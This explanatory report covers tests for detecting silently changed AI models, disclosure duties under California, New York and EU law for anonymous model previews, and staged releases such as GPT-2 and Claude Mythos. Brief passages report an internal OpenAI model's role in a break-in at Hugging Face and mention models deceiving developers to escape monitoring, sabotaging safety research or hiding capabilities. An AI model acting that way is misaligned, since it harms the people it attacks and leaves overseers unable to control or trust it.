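For step 5, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) recommends the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. If the model has not changed, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as it resembles another old one.

In the formula, x and x′ are two old answers to a prompt, y and y′ are two new answers to the same prompt, k is a score for how similar two answers are, and E means the average over all such pairs:

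MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Gao and colleagues score similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two old answers match at six positions on average, and so do two new ones. If an old and a new answer also match at six, the MMD is 6 + 6 − 12 = 0. If they match at only four, it is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4, and the shuffling in step 6 shows whether a difference of 4 could be due to chance.

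This score is crude because one extra word at the start of an answer moves every later word by a position, so two nearly identical answers can appear to have little in common. But the researchers found that it needed fewer samples than more thorough measures. One alternative counts only exact matches, and a small sample of long answers may contain none.

They tested the method on open models they had altered themselves. Some were quantized, and others had watermarks, slight changes in word choice that let a company recognize its model's text later. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected these changes 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting a copy stored at 16 bits instead of 32, which has little effect on the answers.

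The test always detected a swap between models from different families. For closely related models, such as the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, it succeeded about three times in four. It could also detect additional training, usually after only 42 small steps. Training a model on computer code changed how it continued Wikipedia articles, so a tester may detect an update without guessing which skill the company was trying to improve.

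Other researchers had less success with the method. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, even at a reputable host. The test can therefore flag a host that only uses different software, or miss a real change to the model. Someone testing an open model can measure how often the test misses quantization by first running it on a deliberately quantized copy.

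### Eleven of 31 services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Because Meta had published the weights, the researchers could run the original models themselves and compare the answers. They accepted an endpoint if it matched the original at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so they did not penalize companies for ordinary 16-bit storage.

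Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra, Anyscale and Together AI passed. The researchers disclosed that one of them, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, and said they had shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The answers from Perplexity's version varied less than the original's, which could come from a different setting for randomness, so the large difference doesn't mean that Perplexity was serving another company's model.

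Failing the test also didn't show that the answers were worse. On a set of programming tasks, endpoints with a larger MMD between them tended to differ more in accuracy, but the link was only moderate. A customer whose provider fails the test should next check whether the product still works as intended.

The findings are stronger evidence about disclosure. Only two of the nine companies had published any technique that would alter a model's answers. Fireworks mentioned reusing stored answers for similar requests, and Together AI mentioned quantization. The most expensive test cost 93 cents, so the other companies could easily have run the same comparison.

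### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

One test is cheap at a dollar, but testing a service every hour takes thousands of tests a year. DailyBench, a project that ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Newer methods get more information from each request.

**Log-probability tracking**, from Chauvin and Le Merrer's 2025 paper, uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. The tester sends the letter "x" and requests a one-token reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because the server processes many users' requests together. The method therefore averages them over several replies and applies a permutation test to the averages.

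At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with log-probability tracking cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For small changes, such as a few steps of extra training, log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and the MMD test scored 0.670. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned the probabilities that tracking requires.

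The researchers followed 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability because the weights are public. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details when asked about suspected changes, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Nobody confirmed any of the 37, but the researchers counted a shift only if it exceeded an endpoint's normal variation by 12 standard deviations, which would have excluded slow or small changes.

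**B3IT**, the method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin and Lalanne, needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer. At temperature zero, the model should always output the likelier word, but when two are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences determine which one it outputs, and both appear when the request is repeated. Any change to the weights is likely to break the tie, and then only one word appears.

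The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change to the model becomes impossible to detect with a prompt that has one clearly most likely output, but with a prompt whose top outputs are tied, the signal grows without limit relative to the noise.

A tie can still look broken by chance. If two words are equally likely, three requests will all return the same word a quarter of the time. B3IT therefore uses five prompts. If the prompts are independent, all five ties will look broken by chance only about once in a thousand tests.

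In laboratory tests, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tried. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 cheap endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes, including Together AI's Mistral redirection. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. Cheap services may change more often, or B3IT may detect more of the changes. But only one of the eight was confirmed, so false alarms could also explain some of the difference.

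**API-TAIL** deals with a host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, requires the tester to have the advertised model's weights. The tester runs the model and calculates how surprising each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest host may use a different temperature or its own system prompt, which makes all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. API-TAIL first adjusts for this shift, then counts the answers with a z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest host's settings would produce.

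One API-TAIL test of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, plus a few minutes on an AI chip. Among 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings.

The results were poor when the substitute was the previous version of the same model. In one such case, API-TAIL never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. A dishonest host could save money this way with little risk. Still, the MMD test did worse in the same study, detecting none of the 10% substitutions in the trials that included it. The study used a version adapted to allow for many honest settings, which makes any test less sensitive, but the test also detected nothing in a separate check closer to its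 original design.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Text of the answers | Under $1 per test | 77.4% of changes found in the original study's simulations |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | AUC 0.915 |
| B3IT | Text of the answers, at temperature zero | $2.20 a year, hourly | AUC 0.9 |
| API-TAIL | Text of the answers and the model's weights | Under $0.16 per test, plus chip time | Between 0% and 100% of 10% substitutions found, depending on the substitute |

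The accuracy figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods exactly. The methods also don't help detect brief or rare faults. During the first weeks of Anthropic's server problem, only one or two of a tester's 200 requests would have gone to the wrong servers.

A host could also recognize the tests. If it often receives the single letter "x" as a prompt, it could keep sending the old reply. Prompts that look like ordinary work are harder to recognize as tests. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token tests there but not on OpenAI's own API. The researchers who noticed this did not report a reason.

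People who use a closed model through a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those of the official service. *KBF* (2026) does this with factual questions near the limit of what a model knows, keeping those that the official model answers consistently and, where useful, those that a cheaper model answers differently. Because this method treats the official service as the standard, it can't reveal changes the maker has made to that service. *Real Money, Fake Models*, which audited 17 unofficial resellers, warns that models on official services may also receive undisclosed training. It adds that such tests can't show whether a substitute is a quantized copy, a retrained one or another version, and that a good enough imitation could pass them.

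### What a pinned version name guarantees

Many companies offer pinned model names, which include a date or version number, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A company can switch a general name like "gpt-4o" to a newer version whenever it chooses. By offering a pinned name, it leads customers to expect the same model for as long as the name works.

The best evidence that a provider can keep a model unchanged comes from OpenAI's endpoints. Log-probability tracking found no changes on 19 of them over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. At the average rate for all companies, it would have found about six. It did find a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, so the same model may be less stable at another host.

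The version in an open-weight model's name refers to the published files, but the host decides how to run them and can quantize the weights, change the software or add a system prompt. The tests found three suspected changes in Fireworks' service for DeepSeek-V3-0324 between June and December 2025, although DeepSeek's files for that version had stayed the same. Together AI's redirections show that a host can also serve a different model under the same versioned name.

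A pinned name doesn't guarantee constant quality either. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same name while requests to it were going to the wrong servers. Safety filters outside the model, and the rules that decide which requests they stop, can also change.

Customers who need stable behavior should still use a pinned name, since a general name doesn't even promise stability. They should ask the provider in writing whether the pinned name also covers precision, hidden instructions and routing, how much notice they will get of a change, and what will happen to their requests when the provider retires the version. The answers also matter to regulators, because they may approve a model once and assume it stays the same, and because a substantial modification can create new legal duties.

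A company that can't accept any unannounced change has to run an open-weight model on its own machines, with fixed software and a saved copy of every setting. Everyone else can run a cheap test every day and a set of real tasks with known answers every month. If the daily test indicates a possible change, they should run the real tasks immediately, before asking the provider what has changed.

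## What must be disclosed, and who answers for the model

Three laws require the makers of large AI models to publish or hand over documents when they release one. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Neither state law mentions code names or anonymous previews, so a lab's duties in those cases depend on how regulators and courts interpret general terms such as "deploy".

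Suppose a lab that earned more than $500 million last year has trained a new model with 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. It puts the model on a gateway as "Heron Alpha", lets anyone use it free for a week, and announces it under its real name on the eighth day.

### Which models the laws cover

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. New York uses the same threshold. In both states, developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

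The European thresholds are much lower. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a language model normally counts as general-purpose above 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

Heron Alpha is above all of these thresholds, but many real previews are not. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token. GLM-5.3-Flash, the model behind Ox Alpha, has 18 billion active weights, so each token took about 108 billion operations. Z.ai would have needed about 930 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, and training runs usually use tens of trillions. The estimate leaves out later training, which also counts, but the gap is so wide that Ox Alpha was very probably too small for either state law to apply. It would have passed the EU's lower threshold after less than one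 trillion tokens.

A large lab can therefore preview a small model anonymously without having to give California or New York a report on it. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model is above the computation threshold, because labs seldom publish how much computation they used for training.

### The transparency report in California

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The report must include the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

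A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. This framework is the plan each large developer must publish for finding and reducing such risks. The developer can put all of this in a system card.

A lab can hardly meet this duty and stay anonymous, since it has to publish the report on its own website. The report doesn't have to name the model, however, which may leave a loophole. Heron Alpha's maker could try publishing a report on "a new model" without mentioning Heron, but journalists would probably link the two by their dates within hours. The state could also object that a report is not "clearly and conspicuously" published if the people using the model can't tell that it applies to them.

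SB 53 sets penalties only for large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect penalties, and during an anonymous preview, the Attorney General would first have to find out who made the model and how much computation went into it. An employee is the most likely source of that information, and SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop staff who work on serious safety risks from reporting violations to the Attorney General.

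### Is a free public preview an evaluation?

The transparency report is due only if the lab "deploys" the model. California defines this as making the model available to someone else, free or paid, for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This exception plainly covers a testing company that examines a model under contract, but no regulator or court appears to have decided whether it also covers a preview open to everyone.

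Heron Alpha's maker can reasonably argue that it does. The preview lasts a week and the lab studies the results, and Z.ai said it ran a similar test to get feedback. OpenRouter's agreement even treats users' content as something they provide in exchange for access.

On the other hand, most people use a free coding model to get their own work done, and the lab also gains publicity and future customers. OpenRouter's listing for Ox Alpha described the model as designed for "production workloads", which makes it harder to call such a preview an evaluation. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, one of which is to give the public timely information, and this favors a narrow exception.

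Whether the exception applies depends largely on whose purpose counts and which purpose is "primary", and SB 53 defines neither. There is a stronger case for exempting an arena test, where visitors vote on two answers and the vote is itself an evaluation, than a week of unlimited use inside a coding tool. If the exception covers Heron Alpha, the report is due on the eighth day, when the model launches. Otherwise the report was due on the first day, and even a perfect system card published at launch would be a week late.

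A cautious lab could avoid the question by publishing its report before the preview, but it would then give up most of the secrecy.

### New York from January 2027

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of "deploy", including the exception for development and evaluation, and requires the same transparency report. A California ruling on previews would not bind New York's courts, but they would probably consider it.

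The act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and a gateway open to the whole country would almost certainly have users there. SB 53 has no such location clause, and it is also unclear how California would enforce it against a lab in China.

New York, unlike California, also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its main owners, three contact people and "all names" under which it does business. If a lab offered a model as the work of an invented firm, as OpenRouter did with "Cypher Labs", the office could argue that the statement should have listed the invented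 name.

The statement would give New York a contact for questions about Heron Alpha, but only after the office had worked out which developer to ask. The act does not expressly require a list of code names, but the office decides what else the form must contain, so it could ask for them.

### The European Union

The EU's rules apply when a company places a model on the market, which means making it available there for the first time. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines making a model available to include any commercial supply, even if users pay nothing. A lab that tests a product it intends to sell is very likely engaged in commercial activity.

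The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market, including a first release through an API, through a chatbot on a website, or as a download from a public repository. Heron Alpha fits the API example if people in the EU can use it. The EU has no general exception for evaluation like the one in the two states. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping, but only before they reach the market. Its exception for supervised tests in real-world conditions covers AI systems, not models on their own.

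The code name could also make it unclear who the provider is, because the law defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark". Heron's maker could argue that "Heron Alpha" is not its name, especially if the gateway's staff invented it, as OpenRouter's did with Quasar. Read literally, the definition would then leave the model with no provider. Examples in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines suggest that the maker is still the provider, because they treat a company that develops a model and places it on the market as the provider without considering the name. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

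Calling the preview an early checkpoint doesn't exempt the lab either, because the Commission treats every version that a company develops from one large training run as the same model. But if Heron Alpha is a newly tuned version of a model already on sale in Europe, the same rule means that the preview places no new model on the market, and the lab only has to keep its existing documents up to date.

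If Heron is new, its maker needs several documents by the first day of the preview:

- a public summary of the training data, and a copyright policy
- technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request
- information for companies that build the model into their own products

The last of these is hard to provide through a gateway, because the lab may not know who those companies are. A lab based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it releases the model.

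Because Heron took more than 10^25 operations to train, its maker should have notified the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross that threshold, possibly before training began. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks. Labs can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it give the AI Office a safety report before placing such a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office could therefore have a safety report on Heron before the public knew the model existed.

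The Commission gained the power to fine companies over these duties on August 2, 2026, 18 days before Ox Alpha appeared. The Next Web puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global turnover. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A lab could avoid the European duties for a week by keeping Heron out of the EU. The Commission says the exclusion has to be "clear and unequivocal". Ox Alpha's listing had a note that the model was not available through "EU in-region routing", but that refers to one way of handling requests, not to whether Europeans may use the model.

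### Documents for each kind of release

For models large enough to qualify, the developer owes the following documents:

| Kind of release | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous preview | Transparency report by the first day, unless the preview is mainly an evaluation | Training summary and other documents by the first day; code signatories also send the AI Office a safety report beforehand |
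| Weights posted without an announcement | Transparency report by the time of the upload | The same, though an open license removes some duties if the model poses no systemic risk |
| Leaked weights | Probably no transparency report; an incident report if the leak causes death, injury or a catastrophe | Code signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days |
| Silent change | New transparency report if the change is substantial | Updated documents; code signatories review the risks before a significant update |

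A lab that posts a model's weights would struggle to rely on the evaluation exception, since anyone can keep the files and build products with them. After a leak, the developer can argue that it never "made available" the model.

A company that silently changes a model largely decides for itself when it owes a new report. SB 53 requires each large developer's framework to describe how the company determines that a change is substantial, but the law sets no test of its own. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so a rule based on the company's own expectations might not have required a report, even if the law had been in force and the model had been large enough to be covered.

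### Late and missing safety documents in 2025

Two disputes from the spring of 2025 show how labs explained missing documents when publishing them was still voluntary. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card. The company said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that the card had little detail.

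In April OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate one. People had just been using the model under the names Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, so they had no system card during the preview or at the launch.

Neither explanation would be enough under SB 53. The law has no exception for "experimental" releases, so Google would have had to show that it gave people access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The law also defines "frontier" by training computation, so a company can't exclude a model just because a stronger one exists. OpenAI's explanation would work only if GPT-4.1 had taken no more than 10^26 operations to train.

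### Alleged breaches of SB 53 in 2026

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that the framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

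OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of autonomy and relied on substitutes.

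Critics rejected both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks alone. The group also thought OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

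The dispute matters beyond this one model because SB 53 makes a company's own safety plan binding. If a company can wait until the day it releases a model to explain what its plan meant, the plan restrains it very little. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project complained again in September, saying that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint is closer to the problem of anonymous previews, since it concerns missing documents. But OpenAI had announced Astra under its own name, so anyone could compare what it had promised with what it published, which is impossible when a model's maker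 is unknown.

### Models used only inside a lab

In California and New York, a developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps internal. But a large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the new office has to agree to it. Both states exempt these summaries from public-records requests.

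In the EU, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service provided to others, or if it affects people's rights. A model that writes most of a lab's product code might qualify, though the Commission doesn't discuss that case. The duty to manage systemic risk starts with the main training run. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guidelines give little explanation of how a company's duties apply before a model reaches the market.

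In July 2026, OpenAI's internal model IM1 played the main part in a break-in at Hugging Face. California's SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the law, called the omission a mistake.

The definitions suggest why. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most incidents count only if they cause death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

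California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. In September he subpoenaed OpenAI, and his office said it was also monitoring whether the wider industry followed California's laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. These are allegations, and the case has barely begun. If the state wins, labs will have a stronger reason to document their safeguards before a model has any users.

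### Who is responsible during a preview

At least four parties stand between an anonymous model and the result of its work. Suppose a programmer at a small firm uses Heron Alpha through a coding tool. The tool sends the request to a gateway, which passes it to the lab. The model writes a faulty script, the firm runs it for a client, and the client loses its customer records.

**The lab** has almost all the duties described above because the laws place them on the model's developer, and using someone else's website doesn't transfer them.

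**The gateway** has few legal duties. On Ox Alpha's page, OpenRouter stated that it only routed requests and was not the model's "developer, owner, or provider". A company can't escape a legal duty by denying it, but this statement fits the rules fairly well. Firms that only host other companies' models or build on them are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the EU, a lab that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. A gateway takes on more risk if it makes up a developer for the model, because a customer could claim to have relied on the false name.

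**The coding tool's maker** is also not a frontier developer if it only builds on the model. In the EU, however, it may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, meaning the finished product that contains the model. It can also become the provider of the model itself if the lab has clearly excluded the EU and the toolmaker offers a product containing the model there anyway. A toolmaker that adds a stealth model should therefore ask the gateway, in writing, whether the lab permits use in the EU.

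**The firm** chose to run the script and has a contract with the client, so it will probably have to answer first, whatever the model's maker did wrong. It may also find it hard to pass on the cost, since it used a free service from a company it can't name. If the client's records included personal data from Europe, The Next Web points out that European data protection rules require the firm to sign a contract with the company that processes the data and check where the data will end up. The firm can't do either while the lab is anonymous.

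### Whom a harmed person can contact

The client in this example should start with the firm. Someone who used the model directly should write to the coding tool and the gateway, because theirs are the only names on the screen. A useful complaint includes the code name, the exact time, the request ID if the tool shows one, and a copy of the prompt and the answer. The user should also ask the gateway to keep its records and forward the complaint to the lab. They should save a copy of the model's listing too, because the gateway may change or remove it after the preview.

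The gateway may refuse to name the lab, and its agreement with the lab may require it to refuse, though a court could probably order it to disclose the name. Waiting for the maker to come forward may be quicker, since Ox Alpha's users had a company to write to after six days, but a maker does not have to come forward.

The contact address in California's transparency report would solve much of this, but only if the lab has published a report and the person can connect it with the code name. New York's disclosure statement also lists contact people, but they are there to answer questions from government.

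Neither state law gives a harmed person a new way to sue. The RAISE Act expressly rules out private lawsuits based on it and allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written before SB 53 passed, quotes Wiener's assurance that the bill brought "no liability" for the harm a model does. Both laws leave other laws in place, so a person can still bring an ordinary claim, such as one for negligence or breach of contract.

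Members of the public can report the most serious harms, called critical safety incidents, to California's Office of Emergency Services, and New York is to set up a similar channel. A report must include the date, a description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to name the developer, so somebody hurt by an anonymous model could still file one. But California's office is required to review only the reports that developers submit, so it may ignore one from the public.

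### Did anyone test the model first?

The public record rarely shows whether a lab tested a model for safety before an anonymous preview. Ox Alpha's listing described what the model was for, how much text it could take in and what happened to users' data, but it included no safety results. Z.ai may have run safety tests, but users had no way to find out.

In the clearest case, Microsoft began its early GPT-4 test in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed it, and the public found out only about two years later.

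Even a complete transparency report might not show whether a lab tested its model before giving outsiders access. SB 53 requires a summary of the risk assessments and their results, but not the dates of the tests or the checkpoint the lab used. A lab could preview a model one week, test it the next, publish a full system card the week after, and leave readers with the impression that the tests came first. Regulators and large customers should ask for the dates when the lab finished its risk assessment, fixed the checkpoint for the preview, and first gave an outsider access.

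## How these practices compare with staged release

In a staged release, a lab announces a model under its own name and widens access in steps. Between steps, it tests the model and watches how people use it. An anonymous preview also comes before a full launch and gives the lab early evidence, so a lab could reasonably ask why it shouldn't count as a first stage.

### GPT-2 in four steps

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in fluent English. The company published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but held back the other three. It worried that people would use the strongest one to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. The rest followed over the next nine months:

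| Date in 2019 | Number of weights in the version released |
|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August 20 | 774 million |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI said the stages would give people time to study the models, discuss their effects on society and judge the consequences of each release before the next. Each stage made a model available to download, so OpenAI could withhold the next model but could not recall the ones it had already released.

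In the meantime, OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. A team at Cornell University asked readers how credible they found the model's text. Another, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. Other partners studied the model's biases and how easily software could recognize its writing.

Some of this work influenced OpenAI's final decision to release the largest model. Cornell's readers gave that model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. OpenAI cited the small increase over the 774-million version as a reason for the release. It had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, though it did not consider the detector accurate enough to rely on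 alone. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, which they saw as an ordinary advance on earlier models. They complained that the warnings had won the company headlines while academics could not check its results. The delay also had a limited effect. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of it, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing.

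OpenAI had already answered much of this in February, when it acknowledged that others could reproduce the model and said the delay would limit how many did so at first and leave time for a discussion. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. *Claude Mythos*, a 2026 commentary by thezvi, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but the worry about it "highly reasonable" at the time.

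The critics were probably right about the danger. But the delay produced measurements that nobody had in February, and OpenAI published them with its reasons, so outsiders could debate whether the next step was justified.

### Solaiman's scale of access

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI, later placed staged release on a broader scale in the 2023 study of generative AI release that earlier sections cite. The scale has six levels:

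| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's PaLM, when Google announced it |
| Gradual or staged | More with each step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model through the maker's website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Connect their own software to it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the weights | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | Also study the training data and code | BLOOM |

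Moving from the closed end of the scale to the open end reduces the lab's control over misuse but lets outsiders check more. Staged release doesn't quite fit as a single level, because a staged release moves along the scale. GPT-2, for example, went from partly closed to downloadable in nine months.

Solaiman's scale measures what people can do with a model, while secret releases differ from other releases mostly in what people know about the model. Ox Alpha, for instance, belongs on the API level with GPT-3, although OpenAI put its name on GPT-3 and Ox Alpha's users had to guess who made it. A model that fewer people can use can even come with more public information. Hardly anyone could use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but information about its tests was public. Ox Alpha was open to everyone, though nobody outside the companies involved knew whether it had passed any tests.

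### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

The first stage of Mythos Preview's release was internal. According to Anthropic's system card, early signs in training were worrying enough that the company, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got an early version on February 24, and tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself.

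The public learned about the model through the accidental leak described earlier. On March 26 Nolan reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a public, searchable data store, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. The company's publishing software made uploaded files public by default. Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, had found the material independently, and Anthropic closed the store after Fortune told it about the problem.

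The leaked draft already set out a plan to give the model first to organizations that defend software, so the leak did not cause the restricted release. The leak also exposed customer tests that Anthropic had not announced. These tests were not yet a release in the sense used here, but they show that a staged release can also begin in secret.

Anthropic announced the model in April. According to *Project Glasswing*, the company and eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

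Anthropic published the system card at the same time, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. Outside groups, including government bodies, had tested the model for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. According to the card, Anthropic found oversights late in its own testing that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. Anthropic also wrote in the card that it chose to restrict the release, though its safety policy did not require this.

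On June 2, 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Anthropic was expanding access to around 200 organizations, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to everyone a week later.

Fable 5 had guardrails for cybersecurity and biology. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that requests on these subjects went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that users saw a message when this happened. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help deal with malicious use, and said it would not train new models on the data.

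Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that the public model, Fable 5, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which replaced the preview for Glasswing's partners. The partners therefore spent their two months using an earlier model, much as Quasar Alpha's testers had judged an earlier version of GPT-4.1.

Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. Anthropic could withdraw and restore the models because it hosted the weights, but the shutdown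 also abruptly cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

### GLM-5.3 and its delayed weights

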